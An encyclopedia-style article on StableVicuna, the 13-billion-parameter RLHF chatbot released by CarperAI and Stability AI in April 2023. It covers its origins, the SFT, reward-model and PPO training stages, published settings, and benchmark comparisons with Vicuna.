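# StableVicuna: the RLHF chatbot released by Stability AI and CarperAI in April 2023

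## What StableVicuna was and where it came from

StableVicuna is a chatbot with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The research group CarperAI trained it, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, announced it on 28 April 2023 as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce answers that a learned model of human preferences scores highly. OpenAI had used it for ChatGPT, and in early 2023 it was still used mostly by a few companies. The method spread quickly, and a year later Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM*, counted it among the standard steps in making a capable language model. StableVicuna is now of historical interest as an early attempt, by people outside the big laboratories, to run the whole procedure on a chatbot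 that others could download.

### The release

The download consisted of delta weights, the numerical difference between StableVicuna and LLaMA 13B, a language model from Meta. Delta weights don't work on their own, so users had to apply to Meta for the original LLaMA weights and then combine the two with a short script from CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B*. People who only wanted to try the chatbot could use a public demo on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Stability AI also showed screenshots of a chat interface "in the final stages of development" and promised a bot on its Discord server.

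Duy Phung of CarperAI trained the model. A contributor who goes by Philwee helped evaluate it, and Jonathan Tow of CarperAI worked on the demo with two people from Hugging Face. The team behind OpenAssistant, another open chatbot project, gave CarperAI early access to its human feedback data. According to the commit history of CarperAI's *stable-vicuna-13b-delta* (2023), Phung uploaded the weights on 26 April, two days before the announcement, and the documentation was edited many times on announcement day.

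The two organizations' accounts leave it slightly unclear who made StableVicuna. In the changelog of *StableLM* (2023), Stability AI listed it as "our RLHF fine-tune". CarperAI named Phung as the trainer and thanked Stability AI for support without which the work "would not have been possible". These accounts are consistent if Stability AI supported the project and CarperAI's people did the training.

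### CarperAI and trlX

CarperAI grew out of EleutherAI, a research collective that began as a Discord server and later trained large open language models. According to EleutherAI, one of its members, Louis Castricato, noticed that nobody in open source was directly trying to build anything like InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that used RLHF to follow instructions. Castricato set out to do so in spring 2022, and within about eight months the group had 13 full-time members and more than 40 volunteers. Sources describe its affiliation differently. *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper from the collective, describes CarperAI as a lab within EleutherAI, while a later EleutherAI post lists it as one of three groups that had left to start their own organisations. Habib, in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, calls it a subsidiary of Stability AI.

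CarperAI's original plan was more ambitious than StableVicuna. It announced that it would train and release an instruction-following model with a group of partners, including Scale AI and Humanloop, which would help collect new human feedback. Habib said the model would have 70 billion parameters. StableVicuna has less than a fifth as many, builds on another group's chatbot, and uses preference data that others had already collected.

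trlX is CarperAI's open-source software library for RLHF training. The user supplies a language model and some way of scoring its output, and the library adjusts the model towards higher scores. One toy example in CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X* rewards the small model GPT-2 for each appearance of the word "cats". For StableVicuna, a model trained on human preferences did the job of the cat counter. An earlier library, trl, to which Leandro von Werra contributed, inspired the project, and CarperAI's main addition was scale: trlX can spread training across many processors. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, put its reach at 70 billion parameters and beyond, so a 13-billion-parameter model was well within range. Phung and Tow are among the paper's authors, with affiliations to both CarperAI and Stability AI.

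### The three stages of training

CarperAI followed what was by then the usual sequence for RLHF.

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on example prompts and answers. The model learns to imitate the answers.
2. Developers then train a reward model on preference data, which are records of which of two answers to the same prompt people preferred. The finished reward model gives any answer a single score.
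3. In the last stage the chatbot writes answers and the reward model scores them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers in small, limited steps.

Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains that RLHF needs a starting model that already responds well to varied instructions. CarperAI largely met this requirement by choosing a chatbot that other people had already fine-tuned.

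### From LLaMA to StableVicuna

StableVicuna descends from LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that Meta described in a February 2023 paper. LLaMA gave researchers a strong base model that they could run and modify themselves. Meta had trained it to continue text, without instruction tuning, and it tended to answer questions poorly.

Alpaca followed on 13 March. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made it by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 demonstrations of instruction-following generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Alpaca showed that LLaMA could be trained to follow instructions, at least for one exchange at a time, at a cost of less than $600.

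Vicuna's developers, a team of students and faculty from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), dated 30 March, describes how they modified Alpaca's training recipe to handle several turns of dialogue and raised the maximum text length from 512 to 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Training the 13-billion-parameter version took one day on eight processors and cost about $300, while LMSYS reports that training LLaMA at that size took 135,000 processor-hours.

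The developers also reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. They called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but the figure was widely repeated. *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) later cited "90% ChatGPT Quality" as an example of a claim that means little without rigorous testing.

StableVicuna is built on Vicuna v0, the first version of the Vicuna weights. CarperAI trained it further with SFT on a mixture of three datasets, then trained a reward model and ran PPO. StableVicuna is only loosely descended from Alpaca, since Vicuna borrowed Alpaca's recipe but not its weights. However, CarperAI's SFT mixture included Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations, which Vicuna had not used.

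### Why most open chatbots stopped after SFT

Stability AI's explanation was that RLHF is complex, which seems right but incomplete. SFT updates one model against a fixed set of answers. Synced's *ColossalChat* (2023) describes a typical PPO stage as involving four models: the chatbot in training, the SFT model it started from, the reward model, and a "critic" used to estimate how good the chatbot's output is. All four take up memory, and the chatbot has to generate the training data during training. Havrilla and colleagues wrote trlX because PPO "quickly becomes a challenge to implement and scale".

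The other obstacle was getting preference data, which require people to compare answers. Stability AI noted that OpenAssistant, Anthropic and Stanford had only recently released such datasets for chat. Demonstrations were easier to get, since developers could generate them with OpenAI's models for a few hundred dollars or collect conversations that users had posted online.

It was also not obvious that RLHF was worth the trouble. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. A LessWrong link post, *Alpaca*, concluded that RLHF helps but "is not essential", since OpenAI's model had gone through RLHF and Alpaca had not. That inference is weaker than it looks, because Alpaca learned from text-davinci-003's answers and could copy whatever RLHF had done to them. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers in the same way. The near-tie is some evidence that imitation works on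 short, single-turn questions, but little evidence about how to get a good chatbot without an RLHF-trained model to imitate. Still, a small team in March 2023 could get most of the visible benefit for a few hundred dollars, so it's understandable that many went no further than imitation.

### Was it the first?

Stability AI called StableVicuna the "AI World's First Open Source RLHF LLM Chatbot" in its headline (LLM stands for large language model), but made the narrower claim of "first large-scale" in the text. The news site The Decoder printed both versions in one article.

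The headline version is hard to defend, because of ChatGLM-6B. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI released this Chinese and English chatbot on 14 March 2023, more than six weeks before StableVicuna. In the release-day documentation for THUDM's *ChatGLM-6B* (2023), the developers already named RLHF among their training methods, next to SFT. Chia and colleagues classified it accordingly: of the eleven open instruction-tuned models in their overview, ten have the label "supervised" and only ChatGLM has the label RLHF. (They left StableVicuna out of that overview, although they tested it elsewhere in the paper.)

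It is unclear how much RLHF ChatGLM-6B received. Chia and colleagues listed its instruction data as "unknown". Zeng and colleagues, who built ChatGLM, wrote in 2024 that the 6B model's pre-training was "supplemented mostly by SFT", and that before the launch they were only "starting to examine" how to apply RLHF effectively. This suggests that the model received a little RLHF, or conceivably that its developers documented RLHF it had not received. StableVicuna might have been the first open RLHF chatbot only in the second case, which would require ChatGLM-6B's developers to have been wrong about their own model.

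Two other projects came close in the weeks between:

- **ColossalChat**, from the company HPC-AI Tech, appeared on 29 March with its own claim to be first. Synced carried the announcement, which described a complete RLHF pipeline on LLaMA and made no mention of ChatGLM-6B. The code covered models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, but the demo ran a 7-billion-parameter model, Coati, that HPC-AI Tech (2023) itself called "just a baby model" without the ability to hold a conversation over several turns. Stability AI's announcement lists Colossal-AI among training frameworks, which seems fair.
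- **StackLLaMA**, from Hugging Face, dates from 5 April. Beeching, Belkada and colleagues, in *Llama-se-rl-peft*, describe a LLaMA model that they took through SFT and then reinforcement learning against a reward model, using questions and answers from the Stack Exchange sites. They published the resulting adapter weights, a small add-on to the base model. It answers questions in the style of those sites and is not a general chatbot, so it counts against "first open RLHF model" and not against "first open RLHF chatbot".

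The claim that StableVicuna was first holds if "large-scale" sets a minimum size somewhere between 7 and 13 billion parameters. StableVicuna has 13 billion, roughly twice as many as any other candidate. ChatGLM-6B has 6.2 billion, and Coati and StackLLaMA have 7 billion each. But Stability AI gave no threshold, and 13 billion was not large by the standards of the time. LLaMA itself went up to 65 billion, and CarperAI had been planning a model with 70 billion.

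StableVicuna was not open source by a strict definition. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry, CarperAI did not publish the training code, the weights do not work on their own, and the licensing is only partly open. In 2023, people used "open source" more loosely, to mean roughly that the weights could be downloaded. ChatGLM-6B also meets that definition, and its download was a complete model that required no application to Meta.

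StableVicuna appears to have been the first downloadable general-purpose chatbot above 7 billion parameters to go through all three stages of RLHF training. CarperAI also named the preference datasets and published the PPO settings, whereas the release-day documentation for ChatGLM-6B gave little more than the name of the method.

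## How the model was trained

Stability AI and CarperAI published the datasets for the first two stages of training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward modeling, and the settings for the third. They did not publish the settings for the first two stages, so parts of the account below are based on how the same people used trlX elsewhere.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT trains the model to give a higher probability to each next token of the example answer. The resulting model was the starting point for both later stages.

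The largest of the three SFT datasets was GPT4All Prompt Generations, with 437,605 prompts and responses that, according to Stability AI, were generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Alpaca contributed 52,000 demonstrations generated by text-davinci-003. The third dataset, OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), is the only one written by people. It has 161,443 messages in 66,497 conversation trees and 35 languages. Each tree starts from one prompt and branches where people wrote different replies to the same message. CarperAI lists English as StableVicuna's only language, but neither organization explained whether the conversations in other languages were used in training.

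Stability AI and CarperAI disagree about which model generated the responses in the GPT4All dataset. On StableVicuna's download page, CarperAI credited GPT-4 and rounded the number of responses to 400,000. Stability AI credited GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is almost certainly correct, because the title CarperAI cites for GPT4All on the same page ends in "Data Distillation from GPT-3.5-Turbo". The dataset's name probably caused the error, which makes the training data look better than it was because GPT-4 was a much stronger model.

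Language models generated most of the SFT data. If CarperAI used all three datasets in full and each OASST1 message counts as one example, OpenAI's models wrote the answers in 75% of the examples. The true share was probably higher, because many OASST1 messages are prompts rather than answers. Vicuna had already been trained on ChatGPT conversations, so by the end of this stage the model had mostly learned to imitate OpenAI's chatbots and, to a lesser extent, OpenAssistant's volunteers.

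It is unclear whether CarperAI trained StableVicuna on whole dialogues or only on the assistant's replies during SFT. This choice can matter as much as the choice of data. In experiments with other models, Havrilla and colleagues trained only on the assistant's replies, and SFT still lowered scores on standard benchmarks. A 6.9-billion-parameter model fell from 15% to 3% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, and the drop was larger when they trained on whole dialogues. They concluded that a high-quality SFT dataset is important.

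### The reward model

CarperAI built the reward model from the finished SFT model. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial on an earlier trlX project, has code for the usual method, which replaces the part of the network that predicts the next token with a new layer that outputs a single number. The reward model therefore presumably had about 13 billion parameters, like the chatbot it scored. Havrilla and colleagues found that starting from an SFT model raised a reward model's accuracy by up to 2%.

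Three datasets supplied the preferences, and each records them differently:

- OASST1 contributed 7,213 preference samples. Volunteers ranked alternative replies to the same message, and a ranking converts easily into pairs of a better and a worse reply.
- Anthropic's HH-RLHF contributed 160,800 labels about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each record has a dialogue that ends with the user's turn, followed by two possible replies from an AI assistant, of which a person chose one.
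- Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contributed 348,718 preferences in 18 subject areas, "from cooking to philosophy". These come from Reddit. Each record has a post that asks for something and two comments on it, and the preferred comment is the one with more votes although it appeared later. The condition on timing removes cases where a comment got more votes only because more people had time to read it.

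CarperAI gave the size of SHP as 385,000. It was probably counting the whole dataset, and Stability AI only the training portion.

Neither organization published the mixing weights. If CarperAI used all three sets in full, OASST1 made up about 1% of the comparisons, HH-RLHF 31%, and SHP, which is based on Reddit votes, 67%. Reddit votes are reasonable data about what people like to read, but the voters were not judging a chatbot and may have rewarded jokes or agreement as well as good answers. Only the HH-RLHF pairs compare text from an AI assistant, which is what the reward model had to score during PPO. OASST1 was closest to the intended use in another way, because its volunteers set out to write and rank good assistant replies, but it was too small to have much influence unless CarperAI gave it extra weight.

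Neither organization named the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. Stability AI wrote that the project followed OpenAI's earlier RLHF papers, and Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, give the loss from one of those papers. For a single pair of answers it is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

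where each $r$ is the score of one answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes much harder on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.

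The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A score of 3 means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. The loss also doesn't account for how strong a preference was, so a comment that narrowly won on Reddit counts as much as a reply that an annotator thought far better.

The accuracy of StableVicuna's finished reward model is unknown. The best one that Havrilla and colleagues trained on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF agreed with people on 72% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In a different training method, they also tried replacing the reward model's scores with +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. This worked better, which they attributed to errors in the learned scores. StableVicuna's reward model had more data but also a more mixed set of preferences to learn, so its accuracy could have been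 higher or lower than 72%.

Stability AI wrote that CarperAI used trlX to train the reward model, but the training methods listed in trlX's *Configs* are PPO, SFT and ILQL, with no entry for reward models. The reward model code probably came from the library's example scripts, which include those for the Weights & Biases tutorial.

### The PPO loop

StableVicuna was produced by training the SFT model with PPO, using the reward model and a collection of prompts. According to trlX's *RL Trainers*, the library takes a group of prompts, has the chatbot write replies, and compares the chatbot's probabilities with those of a reference model. CarperAI's settings used groups of 16 prompts, and trlX repeated these steps until it had 128 replies. PPO then made four passes over those replies to update the chatbot, after which trlX discarded them and collected 128 new ones from the updated chatbot.

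The reward for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability of the reply under the chatbot in training, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is its probability under the SFT model. The average of the logarithm over many replies is the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

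Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. A reply with a score of 2.5 and a logarithm of 6 has a final reward of 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9. Another reply with a score of 2.8 and a logarithm of 12 has a final reward of 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6, so it ends up below the first despite its higher score. The penalty is useful because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. When the penalty was too weak or training went on too long, Havrilla and colleagues saw their chatbots "heavy overfit to the reward model", meaning that the scores rose without a matching improvement in the answers.

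### The clipped update

PPO also limits how much the chatbot can learn from any one batch of replies. For each token it calculates the ratio $\rho$ between the token's probability now and its probability when the chatbot wrote the reply. It then maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the clip range, 0.2 for StableVicuna. $A$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better things went after that token than the critic, which predicts the reward still to come, had expected.

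Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the chatbot wrote it, and an advantage of +2. If the first adjustments raise the probability to 0.23, the ratio is 1.15 and the objective is 2.30, so PPO can still increase the objective by raising the probability further. At a probability of 0.24, the ratio reaches the clipping limit of 1.20 and the objective is 2.40. Raising the probability to 0.26 brings the ratio to 1.30, but the objective stays at 2.40 because the clipped ratio is still 1.20. With an advantage of −2, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.16.

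Clipping removes the incentive to move the token's probability past 0.24, but adjustments for other tokens can still move it past that point. Every ratio is exactly 1 before the first adjustment, so clipping matters only once the chatbot differs from the version that wrote the replies. Clipping is necessary because CarperAI made four passes over each batch.

### The published settings

CarperAI published these main settings:

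| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| num_rollouts | 128 | Replies to collect before training on them |
| chunk_size | 16 | Prompts to answer at a time |
| ppo_epochs | 4 | Passes over each batch of replies |
| cliprange | 0.2 | Clip range for the probability ratio |
| init_kl_coef | 0.1 | Starting value of the KL coefficient $\beta$ |
| target | 6 | KL divergence to aim for |
| horizon | 10,000 | How slowly $\beta$ adapts (higher is slower) |
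| gamma | 1 | Discount on later rewards (1 means none) |
| lam | 0.95 | Balance between observed rewards and the critic's estimates |
| scale_reward | None | No rescaling of the reward model's scores |
| cliprange_reward | 10 | Cap on scores in either direction |
| min_length, max_length | 48, 512 | Limits on length, in tokens |

Most of these values are ordinary. Hugging Face's *Trainer* lists the same target, horizon, gamma, lam and clip range as defaults for trl, the library that inspired trlX, but with a starting KL coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0.1. CarperAI may have tested alternatives, but it did not report doing so. Havrilla and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as "notoriously brittle" to these choices.

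The reward model scores only the complete reply, so in a 100-token reply the score comes 99 tokens after the first token. With lam at 0.95, that score enters the first token's advantage directly with a weight of 0.95 to the power 99, or about 0.6%. Nearly all the information about early tokens therefore has to come through the critic's value estimates, and a poor critic would have made the training signal for those tokens mostly noise.

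StableVicuna's training settings also differed from what Havrilla and colleagues recommended later that year. They found that dividing the rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation improved results, but CarperAI's settings for StableVicuna don't rescale the rewards. For their own chatbots, Havrilla and colleagues used a constant KL coefficient of 0.005, a twentieth of StableVicuna's starting value. But the two coefficients aren't directly comparable, because rescaling the rewards changes the weight of a given KL penalty relative to them.

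The length limits probably apply to the prompt and reply together, not just the reply. trlX passes its generation settings to Hugging Face's standard text-generation function, which counts both for models of this type. If so, a 400-token prompt left room for a reply of at most 112 tokens, and the 48-token minimum had no effect when the prompt alone was longer than 48 tokens. CarperAI's PPO stage would then have covered only the first quarter of Vicuna's 2,048-token limit.

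### How the KL coefficient changes

The value of 0.1 is only the initial $\beta$. The target and horizon are settings of a controller that adjusts $\beta$ during training, a method that RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* traces to the first paper on RLHF for language models. The controller raises $\beta$ to pull the chatbot back when it has drifted further than the target, and lowers $\beta$ when the chatbot is closer than the target. One benefit is that separate training runs end up about equally far from their starting model, which makes them easier to compare.

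trlX's developers document these settings differently. In *Configs* they define "target" as a target for the coefficient itself, and "horizon" as the number of steps to reach it. Taken literally, $\beta$ would climb from 0.1 to 6, and a penalty sixty times as strong would probably swamp the reward. This looks like a mistake in the documentation. Havrilla and colleagues, who include several of trlX's developers, list 6 as the "Target KL" in their own settings, and PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* defines the target in the same way.

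If trlX sums the KL divergence over the whole reply, as is usual, a value of 6 means that a typical reply is about 400 times as probable under the tuned chatbot as under the SFT model. For a 200-token reply, that averages only about 3% per token.

The update rule in OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, from a different training library, takes the same three settings:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta \left(1 + \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right) \cdot \frac{n}{\text{horizon}}\right)$$

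where $n$ is the number of steps since the last update. Assume that trlX applies the rule in this form, with $n$ = 128, and that the measured KL divergence is 9. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6 = 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2. Multiplying by 128/10,000 gives 0.00256, so $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 0.100256. If the KL divergence were 3, $\beta$ would fall to 0.099744.

Even at the fastest possible rate, $\beta$ would need about 270 updates to double. In a short run, it would have stayed close to 0.1 whatever the chatbot did. Over several thousand updates, the controller could have changed it substantially. CarperAI did not publish the number of updates, so it isn't possible to tell which happened.

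Later in 2023, researchers introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Unlike PPO, it needs no separate reward model and no new replies during training. DPO could have used the same kind of preference pairs that CarperAI collected. Huang and colleagues called it one of the most widely used alternatives to PPO.

### What remains unpublished

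CarperAI named the datasets and training stages for StableVicuna but left out many details. For SFT and the reward model, the missing details include the learning rates, the number of passes over the data and the proportions of each dataset. CarperAI also published no accuracy figure for the reward model, so it is hard to judge how reliable the reward signal was during PPO.

Neither organization disclosed the prompts, learning rate, batch size or number of training steps used for PPO, or how much of the network PPO could change. trlX lets users freeze most of a model's layers to save memory, and Havrilla and colleagues left only eight layers trainable in their own chatbots. If CarperAI did the same with StableVicuna, PPO changed only eight of its 40 layers. The two organizations also didn't disclose the hardware, training time or cost, although Vicuna's developers had published all three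 for their model.

The trlX paper gives some idea of what a full run might have involved. Its chatbots trained for 9,000 steps with 128 samples per step, or about 1.15 million samples, at learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.000008. StableVicuna's run may have differed, because Havrilla and colleagues used different base models and stopped training early when they saw overfitting. Huang and colleagues later listed more than 20 implementation details they needed to reproduce a single OpenAI result on summarization. CarperAI's table of settings covers only a few of them, so another team could have trained a similar chatbot but would have had to guess many of the choices behind StableVicuna.

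## How well it performed and how it was received

Stability AI said StableVicuna had "strong performance" and gave examples of it doing basic math, writing code and helping with grammar. It published benchmark comparisons with similar-sized open chatbots only as chart images, without giving the figures in the text. In its launch article, *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce*, The Decoder took the charts to mean that StableVicuna was "on par" with earlier open chatbots, a more modest claim than Stability AI's.

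Hugging Face ran the same tests on many open models for its Open LLM Leaderboard. *Adding Evaluation Results*, a proposed edit to StableVicuna's documentation, lists the model's leaderboard scores as 53.3% on ARC (school science questions), 78.5% on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text), 50.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) and 48.4% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). A copy of its parent model, Vicuna 13B, scored slightly lower on ARC (51.7%) and slightly higher on HellaSwag (79.9%) and MMLU (50.8%).

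### INSTRUCTEVAL

The most detailed comparison from the time is INSTRUCTEVAL, which Chia and colleagues published in June 2023. It covers problem solving, writing, and recognizing helpful, honest and harmless answers. The problem-solving part combines MMLU with four other benchmarks. BBH is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, DROP tests counting and arithmetic based on Wikipedia passages, CRASS tests reasoning about what would have happened if something had gone differently, and HumanEval tests whether the short programs a model writes work.

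| Test | Questions | StableVicuna | Vicuna | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 49.2 | 49.7 | −0.5 |
| BBH | 6,511 | 37.5 | 37.1 | +0.4 |
| DROP | 588 | 34.3 | 32.9 | +1.4 |
| CRASS | 275 | 67.5 | 60.9 | +6.6 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 15.9 | 15.2 | +0.7 |
| Average | | 40.9 | 39.2 | +1.7 |

CRASS accounts for about three quarters of StableVicuna's lead over Vicuna in average score, and without it the lead would be 0.5 points. The two models' HumanEval results differ by one problem, 26 solved against 25. Neither model was close to ChatGPT, which averaged 64.5 on the same tests. Most of these tests are too easy for later models, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing StableVicuna with Vicuna.

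Sampling error makes the comparison weaker still. A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives 2.8 points for StableVicuna on CRASS. The standard error of the gap between the two models is about 4.1 points if their errors are independent, so a gap of 6.6 is 1.6 standard errors, short of the two that researchers usually ask for. The other four gaps are all smaller than one standard error.

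This calculation probably understates the evidence for a real gap on CRASS, because both models answered the same questions and likely found many of the same ones hard. The gap would be statistically significant if exactly one model was right on fewer than about 85 questions. But the CRASS gap is the largest of five, and the largest of several noisy differences tends to be an overestimate. StableVicuna may have been better at this kind of question, but the evidence for a general improvement in problem solving is weak.

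### Helpful, honest and harmless answers

One part of INSTRUCTEVAL asks the model to choose the better of two replies to a dialogue, so guessing would score 50%. It has 221 items, and Chia and colleagues averaged seven runs with the order of the replies shuffled. StableVicuna scored 66.3% and Vicuna 65.9%, a difference of about one item. StableVicuna was ahead on harmlessness (61.7% against 60.3%) and honesty (57.1% against 55.1%) but behind on helpfulness (67.2% against 70.1%). The helpfulness gap is about two of 59 items, which is too small to be good evidence that StableVicuna had become less helpful.

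The near-tie is still a little disappointing. The reward model was trained partly on HH-RLHF's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a larger gain on this test would not have been surprising. But PPO trained StableVicuna to write good replies, and the test measures whether a model can pick them out.

In tests by Chia and colleagues, LLaMA 13B, the base model, scored 61.0 on helpfulness. StableVicuna scored 6.2 points higher and Vicuna 9.1 points higher, which contradicts their statement that neither model improved on helpfulness. Honesty, by contrast, barely changed, from 57.0 for LLaMA to 57.1 for StableVicuna.

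There is little other evidence about safety. CarperAI reported no study of how fine-tuning had affected the model's toxicity.

### Writing and run-on replies

For the writing test, Chia and colleagues wrote 200 prompts, and ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and coherence. StableVicuna averaged 3.21 for relevance and 3.44 for coherence, but these figures are probably unreliable. Each model received eight scores, one per criterion for each of four kinds of writing, and seven of StableVicuna's match those of Dolly V2, an unrelated 12-billion-parameter model, to the second decimal. Only relevance in argumentative writing differs (3.30 against 3.66). Such a close match is very unlikely to be chance, so someone probably copied one model's scores into the other's row. It's not clear which model the shared scores belong to.

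In two sample answers, StableVicuna continued past its reply and wrote the user's next message. One prompt asked for an assessment of the view that ethical concerns should not constrain scientific research. StableVicuna gave three arguments on each side, then produced the marker that opens a user's turn, a new question about genetically modified food, and an answer to that question. ChatGPT rated the whole reply 2 out of 5 for relevance. The other answer, about banning nuclear weapons, ended with an invented request from the user.

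StableVicuna inherited its dialogue format from Vicuna v0, which separates turns with three hash signs. The hash signs are ordinary text, so the software running the model has to detect them and cut the reply off there. Otherwise, the model continues with whatever text is likely to come next, which in a dialogue is often another question from the user.

StableVicuna lacked two improvements made in version 1.1 of Vicuna. According to QuantumBolt, in *Have you considered using the Vicuna v1.1 version for training*, a post on StableVicuna's discussion page, version 1.1 changed the separator to the end-of-text token, which made it easier to tell when to stop generating. It also fixed an error in how the supervised fine-tuning loss was computed.

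Other samples begin with the user marker and a restatement of the question, which suggests that Chia and colleagues sent prompts without StableVicuna's dialogue format. If they did the same in the other tests, they may have underestimated the model. The BBH results give this some support. Including three solved examples in the prompt raised StableVicuna's score by 19 points, from 18.5 to 37.5, while the other five models compared gained between 4 and 14. The examples may have helped StableVicuna mainly by showing what form the answer should take.

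### A less favorable comparison

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) also compared the two models and found StableVicuna worse at most skills. The test has 1,740 instructions from 122 datasets. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on the three skills most relevant to the instruction, using a reference answer and a written rubric. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human scores in a check on 200 instructions with four other chatbots.

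The paper has two sets of scores for Vicuna 13B, one in its comparison with StableVicuna and one in its main results:

| Skill | StableVicuna | Vicuna (direct comparison) | Vicuna (main results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical robustness | 2.36 | 2.27 | 2.26 |
| Logical correctness | 2.61 | 2.52 | 2.57 |
| Logical efficiency | 2.65 | 2.61 | 2.85 |
| Factuality | 3.17 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Commonsense | 3.36 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
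| Comprehension | 3.35 | 3.56 | 3.54 |
| Insightfulness | 2.93 | 3.27 | 3.03 |
| Completeness | 3.39 | 3.70 | 3.44 |
| Metacognition | 3.38 | 3.71 | 3.45 |
| Readability | 4.57 | 4.86 | 4.65 |
| Conciseness | 4.03 | 4.17 | 4.36 |
| Harmlessness | 4.86 | 4.93 | 4.50 |

In the direct comparison, StableVicuna scored slightly higher than Vicuna on the three logic skills and lower on the other nine. If Vicuna's scores from the main results are used as the baseline instead, harmlessness becomes a clear gain, logical efficiency becomes a loss, and the drop in completeness nearly disappears. That baseline may not be fair, since Ye and colleagues could have obtained the main results under different conditions. The losses of about 0.2 in factuality and comprehension appear with either baseline, so they are probably the most reliable findings.

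The FLASK and INSTRUCTEVAL results conflict less than they appear to. In both, StableVicuna is slightly ahead on reasoning and shows no gain in knowledge. Most of its larger losses on FLASK were in qualities of the written answer, such as insight and completeness, which INSTRUCTEVAL's problem-solving tests don't measure.

### RLHF or more fine-tuning?

Both groups attributed the differences between the models to RLHF. Chia and colleagues credited human feedback with a "relatively minor" improvement compared with the effect of instruction data. Ye and colleagues labeled Vicuna "SFT" and StableVicuna "SFT+RLHF". But CarperAI had also trained Vicuna with another round of SFT before PPO, so either stage could have caused any of the differences.

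Some of the evidence points to the extra SFT. Chia and colleagues also tested Alpaca-LoRA, a version of LLaMA trained on Alpaca's demonstrations without RLHF. It beat LLaMA on CRASS by 11.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 10.6 at 30 billion. StableVicuna's SFT data included the same demonstrations, and it gained 8.7 points over LLaMA. Vicuna, which was not trained on them, gained only 2.1. StableVicuna's one sizable advantage in INSTRUCTEVAL could therefore have come entirely from Alpaca's data rather than from PPO.

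The losses in FLASK could have a similar cause. Ye and colleagues suspected that StableVicuna's RLHF data was worse than the ChatGPT conversations used for Vicuna. However, the datasets they listed as RLHF data (OASST1, GPT4All and Alpaca) are the ones CarperAI used for SFT. If they are right that those datasets were worse, the losses began during SFT, and PPO may then have reduced or increased them.

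Testing the model between the two stages would settle the question, but CarperAI didn't release that version. It had published the SFT, reward and PPO models separately for an earlier summarization project, but its Hugging Face page lists only the final version of StableVicuna.

### Reception

Much of the launch coverage stayed close to Stability AI's announcement. Maginative's *Stability AI Introduces StableVicuna* repeated the claim that StableVicuna was the first open-source RLHF chatbot. The Japanese site GameMakers tried the demo and wrote in *オープンソースのチャットAI「StableVicuna」がリリース* (2023) that the chatbot seemed to understand Japanese, leaving aside the accuracy of its answers.

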